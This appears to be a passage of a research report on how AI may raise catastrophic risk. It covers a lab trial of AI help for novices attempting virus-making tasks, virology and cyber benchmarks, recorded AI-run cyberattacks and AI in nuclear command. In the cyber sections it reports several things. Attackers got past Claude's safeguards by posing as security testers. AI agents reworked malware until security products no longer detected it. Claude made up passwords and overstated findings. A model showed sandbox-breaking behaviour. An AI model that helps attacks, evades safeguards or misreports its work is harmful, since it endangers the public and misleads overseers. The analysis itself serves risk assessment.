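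Participants worked for eight weeks, in four-hour sessions, on five tasks that resemble the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Staff gave them goals and safety training but no instructions, and they could attempt each task as often as they liked. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence, and the researchers registered in advance that their main question was how many people in each group would complete all three. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

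Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 people without it (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily explain a difference this small.

The other results were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group did better on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and make progress, even if it didn't help them finish.

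Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might lower the success rate by about a quarter or more than double it. They put the chance of any benefit at about 86 per cent. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison because the team had not registered it in advance.

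### What the trial can and cannot show

A study that finds no significant difference is informative only if it could have detected one. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the much lower completion rate they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Two more successes would have raised the AI group's completion rate to 7.8 per cent, above that of the internet group.

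The trial is evidence against a very large effect. The models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists within eight weeks, and if the true success rate with AI had been above about 13 per cent, a result as low as four successes among 77 people would have been unlikely.

However, even a very low success rate matters for catastrophic risk. Suppose AI raised the share of novices able to make a dangerous pathogen from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. The number of capable novices would double, but a trial of this size would have about an 80 per cent chance of producing no successes in either group.

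The conditions also differed from those of a real attack. In some ways participants had an easier job than an attacker would, because Active Site provided a laboratory and materials and they did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined attacker could continue for years.

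The models have since been superseded, and their mistakes may have held participants back. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) re-examined the trial's records for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In the original count, 56 people in the AI group had passed a planning step that they could do entirely on a computer, but only 12 had then succeeded in the laboratory, which suggested that hands-on work was the main obstacle. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Counting only those 29 raises the success rate for the hands-on part from 21 per cent (12 out of 56) to as high as 41 per cent (12 out of 29).

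Rodriguez and colleagues found that the AI models often gave wrong advice, and that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes. Better advice might have helped more people succeed. But those who planned correctly may have been more careful in the laboratory, so the others might not have matched their 41 per cent success rate even with a correct plan. Only a new trial could settle this, and nobody has yet published one with 2026 models.

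### Expert questions and computer-based tasks

AI models do much better on written tests. SecureBio and its partners developed the Virology Capabilities Test, in which test-takers identify the likely cause of a failed experiment or a way to fix it. The questions are meant to require practical knowledge that is hard to find online. The table combines scores from TIME and from *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* in the Hindustan Times.

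| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Virologists, on questions in their own fields | 22.1% |
| Novices using AI | 28% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 37.6% |
| OpenAI's o3 (2025) | 43.8% |
| The latest models in May 2026 | 55% to 61% |

According to a post by one of the trial's authors for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, o3 outperformed 94 per cent of the virologists within their own specialties. The comparison is imperfect because each virologist answered only part of the test. Still, the companies that make the models did not design the test, and the results are strong evidence that AI has useful knowledge about laboratory problems.

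Novices using AI scored much lower than the latest models did alone. Some of the difference may be due to the models the novices used, but people also need to know what to ask and when to distrust an answer. In the laboratory trial, participants who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) cautions that the virology test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. Scores can also be hard to compare because the report leaves out 172 of the full set's 279 questions, which require images.

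Computer-based tasks come somewhat closer to real research. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, cites a study of eight sets of such tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The laboratory estimate was much smaller, at 1.4, but it measured success in experiments rather than accuracy on questions. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks that combine biology with programming, leading AI agents matched or exceeded human experts. One model also wrote working instructions for a laboratory robot. If such robots become common, novices might need less manual skill, but they would still need access to a robot.

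### Expert users and the companies' thresholds

Experts may gain more from AI than novices because they can recognise bad advice. Anthropic tested this with its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Teams had 16 hours to work on a problem about either rare-earth elements or viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the model's safety documentation by the blogger Zvi, quotes the results. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model.

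However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model often cited barely relevant research and exaggerated how new its ideas were. The exercise suggests that AI saves experts much time on reading and calculation but does not yet give them reliable scientific judgement. The exercise had no comparison group without AI, so the estimates of time saved depend on the opinions of participants and graders.

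Developers use such tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI gave a "High" rating for biological and chemical capability to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on a computer. The rating is for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI had no definite evidence that the agent could do this and applied the rating as a precaution. Anthropic and Google also strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models could give such help.

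Anthropic's rules in 2026 set two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. The company applies safeguards designed for CB-1 to its strongest models but decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Zvi agreed with that decision but complained that Anthropic had not explained what result would have changed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the CB-2 threshold, so findings from before and after the change may not be fully comparable.

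Outsiders have checked some of this evidence. SecureBio and RAND had access to the trial's transcripts and substantially corrected one of its counts. According to Hindustan Times, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria. But the evidence about Anthropic's threshold decisions and its exercise with experts comes mainly from the company itself. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that three outside organisations tested the model before release, but mentions this in connection with the model's unsafe behaviour, not its ability to help with weapons.

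The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies. The Forum had a seat on the trial's advisory board, but Hong and colleagues report that funders had no authority over the design. The trial was also registered in advance and judged blind, which left funders little room to influence the main result.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

None of these tests measures the chance of an epidemic. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how this would change if AI gained particular abilities. The table gives the experts' median answers.

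| Assumption | Yearly chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

A yearly risk of 0.3 per cent means about one such epidemic every 330 years, and 1.5 per cent means about one every 67 years. An epidemic that killed close to the minimum of 100,000 people would fall far short of a global catastrophe, since that is a hundredth of Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold of 10 million deaths.

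Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey that put a similar question to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after August 2025, when the o3 result was already known. Their median was still 0.3 per cent, even though the survey's definition also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. These were different people from the earlier participants, but they evidently did not treat o3's test score as a reason for a fivefold increase to 1.5 per cent.

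Parry and colleagues also asked the group to predict the results of the laboratory trial. The median prediction was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core sequence. Virologists were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. After 65 of the forecasters learned the results, their median forecast of the risk fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a future trial found success rates of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without. They thus expected a fivefold gain in laboratory skill to only about double the risk, presumably because an attack requires other things as well. The forecasts also include accidents, such as laboratory leaks, that do not involve novices using chatbots.

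*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models the risk from lone attackers using historical cases and expert judgement. In one scenario, AI enables a further 10 per cent of people with science or engineering degrees to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The estimated yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker then rises from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. This adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic (12,000 ÷ 0.0085). The result depends heavily on the assumption about graduates, and the trial gives no sign that AI had such an effect in 2025.

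The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought safeguards could together cut the risk from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent, removing about nine-tenths of the increase. Companies would have to keep their leading models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Governments would have to make sellers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders.

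That forecast assumes the safeguards work and everyone adopts them. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month gap in Anthropic's filters, which the company disclosed in its August report. A company also cannot filter requests to a model that people have downloaded and run on their own computers. Screening DNA orders is useful partly because it does not depend on which model an attacker used. In late 2026 the United States imposed new rules on such orders, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

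### Knowledge, hands-on skill or intent

How much AI could raise the risk depends on what prevents attacks now. Some people emphasise *tacit knowledge*, skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn such skills by working with a mentor, not by reading, and adds in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that every step has to succeed. If seven steps each have a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.5⁷, or less than 1 per cent.

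This calculation shows why help with planning alone might achieve little, but it assumes that people get only one attempt at each step. If they could try each step twice, and the attempts were independent, the chance of success at each would rise to 75 per cent and the chance of completing every step to about 13 per cent. But a person who lacks a skill may fail repeatedly for the same reason. The benefit of retrying therefore depends largely on whether AI can explain a failure well enough to improve the next attempt, an ability that the virology test tries to measure.

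*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio, 2026) objects that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. People can learn basic techniques in days or weeks, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure can take years of experience. The paper argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills, which many students and amateurs already have. The trial partly supports this argument, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells. But very few people in either group completed the whole core sequence, so completing all the tasks can be hard even when one of them is easy.

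Others think the main barrier is intent. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the researcher David Manheim points out that most people have no wish to commit terrorism, and that those who do rarely have the expertise or resources for a biological attack. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, draws the opposite lesson from this. He fears that AI could give many malicious people of ordinary talent the ability to carry out such an attack, and that eventually one of them would. They disagree mainly about how many such people exist.

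AI could add to the risk even if it helped only trained scientists. They already have many of the necessary skills, so a modest gain in speed or knowledge could be important if a few of them wanted to do harm. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Such research can also have a peaceful purpose, so this does not establish what the scientists intended. But it suggests that a company that watches only for misuse by beginners could overlook more capable users.

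## Tests and case reports of AI in cyberattacks

A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so an AI agent can carry it out as well as give advice. Making a biological virus, by contrast, still takes laboratory work, even with a recipe from a chatbot. Companies and governments have already caught attackers using agents to carry out cyberattacks, so the evidence includes real cases as well as tests.

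The need for skilled labour has long limited how many cyberattacks a group can carry out. Someone has to find a weakness in the target, work out what systems lie behind it and reach the valuable parts of the network. AI agents do much of this faster than people, and one operator can run many of them against different targets. The operator may also need less skill, because the agents supply some of it.

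A simple formula shows how much labour this could save. If AI does a share *a* of the work, and the time people can spend is the only limit, then:

Attacks per person = previous number ÷ (1 − *a*)

If AI does half the work, a group can attack twice as many targets, and if it does 90 per cent, ten times as many. As the share approaches 100 per cent, labour stops being a limit, and the cost of computing and the quality of the victims' defences matter more.

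### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking control of the whole network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

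In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, chance could explain the difference between 3 and 6. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which includes the kind of computers that run industrial machinery. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

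A model that seems slightly better at single tasks may be much better at completing long attacks. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3 per cent of steps to finish all 32 in 30 per cent of attempts (0.963³² ≈ 0.3), and at about 98.4 per cent to finish in 60 per cent of attempts. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these figures are only illustrative.

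AISI also measures progress with a larger set of short tasks. It estimates how long each would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Over a year, 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 at the faster one.

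Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend, partly because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, which tested ten security professionals for comparison, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. Because the two studies used different tasks and success rates, their rough agreement is stronger evidence of fast progress than either figure alone.

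### What a simulated network leaves out

AISI's simulated networks had no staff looking for intruders and lacked many of the security products that companies use. The tests did not penalize the models for setting off alarms. The models also started inside the network, so they did not have to break in. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but that the tests could not show how it would do against well-defended ones.

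The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 AI models, half American and half Chinese, on a network with some defences. Only Claude Mythos got all the way through, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen gave the models none of the supporting software attackers normally add, so some of the other 17 might do better in practice.

Attacks on industrial systems matter more to global catastrophic risk than attacks on office networks. The security company Frenos asked ten AI models to plan attacks on simulated water and power systems. The three best commercial models produced a workable plan in about 90 per cent of attempts, while the best open-weight model, which anybody can download, did so in 36 per cent (Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*). But Frenos gave the models the information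 about the targets, and some plans omitted essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. Frenos also sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason to want independent confirmation.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" level

OpenAI's safety rules include a "Critical" capability threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines a model as reaching it if, without human help, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working code to exploit them. A model also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

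On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced it could not rule out that its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model, and two days later released it with restrictions on advanced cyber work. OpenAI's main evidence came from experts who tested Astra on a well-protected web browser and operating system. Astra found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

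Irregular, a company that tested Astra together with OpenAI, reports more mixed results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and devices, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved none at the highest difficulty level and did not succeed against any fully hardened target. In tests of avoiding detection, it scored 52 per cent, about the same as its predecessor's 51.

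These results are in some tension with OpenAI's definition, which requires success against "hardened" systems, but "hardened" has no fixed meaning. A browser with all its usual protections is a different target from a bank whose staff are watching for intruders. Astra is clearly much better than earlier models at finding flaws, but there is less evidence that it could exploit them against an alert defender without getting caught.

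A model with "Critical" ability will not necessarily cause a disaster, because OpenAI can restrict who uses that ability. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests from people trying to get round its restrictions, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters are meant to catch the rest. These safeguards do not protect against an open-weight model of similar ability. AISI found that the best open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind the leading closed ones in cyber ability, and that the gap has since narrowed. On that evidence, restricting a model gives defenders months, but probably not years, to fix the flaws it can find.

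### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic disclosed the best-known hostile case in November 2025. Its investigators had discovered in September that a group they call GTG-1002 was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into organisations. The investigators were highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the country does not support hacking.

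According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. People chose the targets, and AI then did 80 to 90 per cent of the work: it looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and sorted the stolen data. People intervened at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to test a client's security.

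Several outside experts doubted that the campaign ran with so little human involvement. In *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science that it looked more like advanced automation under human direction, and that ordinary scripts could have been similarly efficient. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports that the researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the attackers weren't "inventing something new". Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes made up passwords or claimed to have found secrets that were already public, so somebody had to check its work.

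Anthropic's announcement does not explain how the company measured AI's share of the work. Counting commands, which AI issues very quickly, would give AI a larger share than counting important decisions. Anthropic corrected the announcement a day later because it had claimed thousands of requests per second, when the real rate was often several per second.

The difference matters because, by the formula above, a group that left 90 per cent of the work to AI could attack five times as many targets as a group of the same size that left half the work to AI. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University, thought the attacks themselves were trivial but found the way AI coordinated them alarming, a view both sides can accept. The campaign is good evidence that attackers can hand over much routine work to AI, but it gives little reason to think that AI makes them more skilful than a capable human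 team.

### Cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It found that attackers ranging from state espionage services to individuals were now working as GTG-1002 had. One actor whose methods matched those of Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security products detected the actor's tools, AI agents modified the tools until the products no longer detected them. Such automation could take away much of the time that defenders used to gain by learning to recognise an attacker's tools.

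AI also made criminals faster. In one case, AI agents did nearly all the work of stealing access credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Two Chinese undergraduates used Claude to search for unknown flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*.

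Less skilled attackers can exploit known flaws instead of finding new ones. Azerbaijan's National Cybersecurity Agency reported intrusions in which AI ran the main stages and relied on known weaknesses such as unchanged passwords and outdated software (1news.az's *Cyberattacks on local organizations using artificial intelligence recorded in Azerbaijan*). Routine maintenance would stop many such attacks, no matter how capable the model is.

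In November 2026 Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. Russian-speaking hackers set up agents that found flaws and wrote code to exploit them without human involvement, and used the agents against French media, entertainment and education websites, according to LB.ua's *Google* (2026). *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) adds that the tools gave up stealth for speed and left obvious traces. That fits Irregular's finding that Astra had improved at breaking in but not at hiding.

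Whether it was really the first depends on what counts as automated. The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 25 attacks since 2023 that AI ran on its own. It also shows how the number of published reports has grown:

| Year | Reported attacks involving AI | AI carried out at least part of the attack itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 |

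The tracker includes only cases that somebody noticed and reported, and companies and journalists have been paying more attention to AI. It rates the evidence of AI use as confirmed in only about half of the 289 cases since 2023. So although the number of attacks has probably grown, nobody can say by how much. The shift towards AI doing the work is harder to explain by attention alone, because the share of reports in which it did so rose from 16 per cent in 2025 to 45 per cent in 2026.

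Attackers have had less success against machinery. Yeni Şafak reports that in January 2026 a group used Claude to find the monitoring systems of a Mexican water utility but failed to reach the controls. In August five American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated code against a type of industrial controller found in power, water and food plants, according to Snyder's *Time To Get Prepared?*. In October hackers exploited a poorly secured product to make refrigerators heat up in hundreds of French supermarkets, which spoiled food and reportedly started fires. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* found no confirmed evidence that they had used AI.

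### How large the losses have been

No cyber incident has come near Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold for a global catastrophe, which is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The most destructive attack on record is probably NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released in Ukraine in June 2017. Within hours it spread to companies around the world and wiped their computers. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

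On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The outage wasn't an attack, but airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, the Fortune 500 excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly, so the worldwide total would be higher.

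Estimated losses in hypothetical scenarios are much larger. According to Snyder, the research organisation GovAI estimated that an attack leaving 100 million Americans without power for a week would cost $100 billion. In 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London and researchers at Cambridge modelled an attack on a major payments system that disrupted businesses worldwide. They estimated five-year losses of $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion across three levels of severity, with an average of $3.5 trillion.

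| Event or scenario | Estimated loss | Compared with $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion (Fortune 500 only) | 1/1,850 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | 1/1,000 |
| GovAI: week-long regional blackout | $100 billion | 1/100 |
| Lloyd's: attack on payments, average | $3.5 trillion | about a third |
| Lloyd's: attack on payments, most severe | $16 trillion | 1.6 times |

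Only the most severe version of the Lloyd's scenario passes the financial threshold. The average estimated loss is 350 times the damage from NotPetya, so no recorded attack directly supports it. The estimate depends on assumptions about how long payments would be disrupted and how businesses would react. Lloyd's also earns money from insurance against such events. Still, the scenario illustrates how most of the loss could fall on people whose own computers worked but who could not pay or get paid.

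Deaths are much further from the threshold. In February 2021 a winter storm cut off power to roughly 10 million people in Texas, some of them for days, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. At that rate, a blackout affecting 100 million people would kill about 2,500. The rate would surely be higher in an outage that lasted months, because water, medicine and food would run short. But to kill 10 million people, an attack would have to keep the power off in many places for a very long time.

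### Whether failures would stay local or cascade

Past cyberattacks provide some evidence that people can contain and repair the damage. When attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers restored it by hand at the substations within about six hours. After the NotPetya attack, the shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. Recovery is easier because software can be copied and most attacks leave buildings, machines and people unharmed.

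Differences between systems also limit the damage. Power, water and banking use different equipment, and a flaw in one company's product can't be used against another's. GovAI thought an attack on one region of the American grid more likely than a nationwide one because the grid consists of several large regions. Many attackers also don't want a general collapse, since criminals need working banks and spies need working networks.

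People who expect failures to cascade point out that essential services rely on each other and on shared software. Power companies need telephone networks to coordinate repairs, and telephone networks need power. CrowdStrike's update reached less than 1 per cent of Windows computers but stopped airports on several continents. LB.ua notes that researchers recently found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70 per cent of the web. Physical damage would slow recovery further, because manufacturers can take more than a year to replace a large transformer. Even Maersk was lucky to recover essential network data from a single computer in Ghana, which had escaped NotPetya because a power cut had disconnected it.

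AI could weaken the protection that comes from using different systems. Suppose ten regional power grids each have a 10 per cent chance of failing if attacked. If the attacker needs a separate flaw for each grid, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or 1 in 10 billion. If the grids all depend on the same faulty product, the chance could be as high as 1 in 10. But if AI raised the chance of success to 80 per cent for each grid, the chance that ten independent attacks all succeed would be 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, even without a shared flaw. If all ten grids failed, repair crews who could normally help a neighbouring region would be busy in their own.

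Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and they have the advantage of access to their own systems, but they may be slow to act. A company can update a web server overnight, while a water utility may run the same controller for decades and be reluctant to stop it for repairs. AI could therefore make modern software safer while leaving old industrial equipment more exposed.

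Security specialists and AI developers disagree about which dangers from AI deserve attention. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet, according to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, which relays a Financial Times article. Robert Lee, head of the industrial security company Dragos, replied that such talk distracts from the harm criminals and states are already doing with AI. He thinks the situation is less serious than some people imagine but worse than most realise.

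The cases from 2026 mostly support Lee, since they involve people using AI for theft, espionage and sabotage on a scale that societies have survived before. They are weaker evidence about Amodei's scenario, in which agents act without orders and keep attacking while people try to recover. An ordinary attacker eventually stops after being paid, being caught or losing interest. If software kept looking for new flaws to attack, victims would not have the quiet period in which Maersk and the Ukrainian engineers made their repairs.

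Among human attackers, a state at war is the most likely to want to do lasting damage to another country's power and water supplies, and to have the staff and money to sustain the attack. The military response might kill more people than the blackout, especially if the attack reached the systems that control nuclear weapons.

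## War games and the use of AI in nuclear command

If a cyberattack disabled a country's warning satellites or military communications, its leaders might think an enemy was about to destroy their nuclear weapons, and fire them while they still could. Governments may also bring AI into a nuclear crisis themselves, since armed forces are considering it for nuclear command and control. This consists of the sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to decide on and order the use of nuclear weapons. A large nuclear war would be a global catastrophe whatever started it, so AI would add to the risk if it made such a war more likely.

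### From detection to order

The American system consists of more than 200 separate programs, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a memo from a workshop of 30 specialists. The president's orders must always reach the weapons, and nobody must ever be able to use a weapon without them. In a surprise missile attack, the process would run roughly as follows:

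1. Detection: satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines, and radar tracks the missiles.
2. Assessment: officers judge whether the signals are real, how large the attack is and where it is heading.
3. Decision: the president consults advisers and considers the options, with the help of a binder called the Black Book.
4. Order: staff send a coded message to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers, who carry it out.

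Automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). The United States uses older, rule-based AI to combine early-warning data. Public sources do not make clear whether it also uses language models.

In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, considers where newer AI might fit into nuclear command. During assessment, it could combine radar and infrared data with intelligence on whether the enemy's forces are on alert. During the decision, its influence could grow gradually. The Black Book might become a tablet, then link to databases, then offer information the president had not asked for, and eventually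 recommend an action. The president would still decide, but more of his information would come from the software.

After the decision, AI could find a working route for the order if an attack had cut communications. It could also assign another missile to a target when one failed at launch. Long considers rerouting fairly safe but reassignment risky if software can redesign a nuclear attack on its own while the attack is under way.

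The Soviet Union went further towards automating the launch decision. It had no clear line of succession, and its political leaders did not trust the military enough to give commanders authority to launch. They built a semi-automated system called Perimetr. Once active, it would enable a launch under certain conditions without further orders from them. Long thinks a ruler with similar worries might be tempted to use an AI that imitates his own judgement. There is no public evidence that any state has given a modern AI model this power, so the more immediate concern is how AI could affect the people who decide.

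### False alarms and misplaced trust

Nuclear attacks are so rare that even a very accurate warning system could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an attack happens on one day in 100,000, or about once in 274 years. The system always detects it, but also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Then:

Chance that an alarm is real = 0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.0001) ≈ 9%

If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, an alarm would have about an even chance of being real. Long thinks AI could improve warning because it can learn from records of earlier missile launches. He expects the danger of an AI false alarm to be modest compared with the danger from today's partly automated system, though he gives no measurements.

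But officers might also trust the better system more, which could cancel the gain:

False alarms people act on = false alarms × chance that nobody catches the error

If AI cut false alarms by 90 percent, but the chance that nobody caught a given one rose from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5, the risk from uncaught false alarms would double. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why more accurate software would not necessarily make nuclear war less likely.

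Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the workshop, worries more that people will trust AI too much. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 memo, he describes *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. People rely on technology more when time is short and the stakes are high. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov distrusted a satellite warning partly because the system was new. An officer would find it harder to overrule an AI system that had been right for twenty years.

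Small design choices could matter too. The memo contrasts a green box reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected". Both could describe the same event, but the red box would make an attack seem much closer.

AI is also less reliable where it has little to learn from. Test launches provide data on what a missile looks like, but there is no comparable record of how leaders behave in a nuclear war. In Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* (2025), the military analyst Paul Scharre asked, "What is the training data set we have for nuclear war?" Developers could fill the gap with crisis scenarios written by a language model, but the new system would then learn that model's assumptions. It is therefore reasonable to trust AI more to identify a rocket than to infer an enemy leader's intentions.

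### Less time to decide

A long-range missile reaches its target in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. If AI cut assessment time from five minutes to one, the president would have four more minutes to think. Supporters of using AI in nuclear command see this as an important benefit.

Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that fast analysis may encourage fast decisions. Garcia (2026), writing for the Global Challenges Foundation, also warns that leaders may feel compelled to approve a response before they understand what is happening. At the Federation's 2026 meeting, a panelist argued that slowness can calm a crisis because diplomats need time to exchange messages.

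The 2025 memo recommends comparing AI with other ways to gain time. For example, a government could plan to retaliate only after enemy warheads had landed. It would then not need to act on a warning within minutes, and it would know that an alarm was false when nothing exploded. But a government will accept such a plan only if it is confident that enough of its weapons would survive.

The speed of AI could also turn a conventional conflict into a nuclear one. Several armed forces already use AI to analyse intelligence and recommend actions on the battlefield. If two nuclear powers also used autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human orders, each side's machines could react to the other's faster than commanders could follow. A border clash might grow into a major war before either government had decided to fight one. Unlike the damage from the share-trading crash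 of 2010, the damage from such a war would be impossible to reverse.

### Fear of a disarming strike

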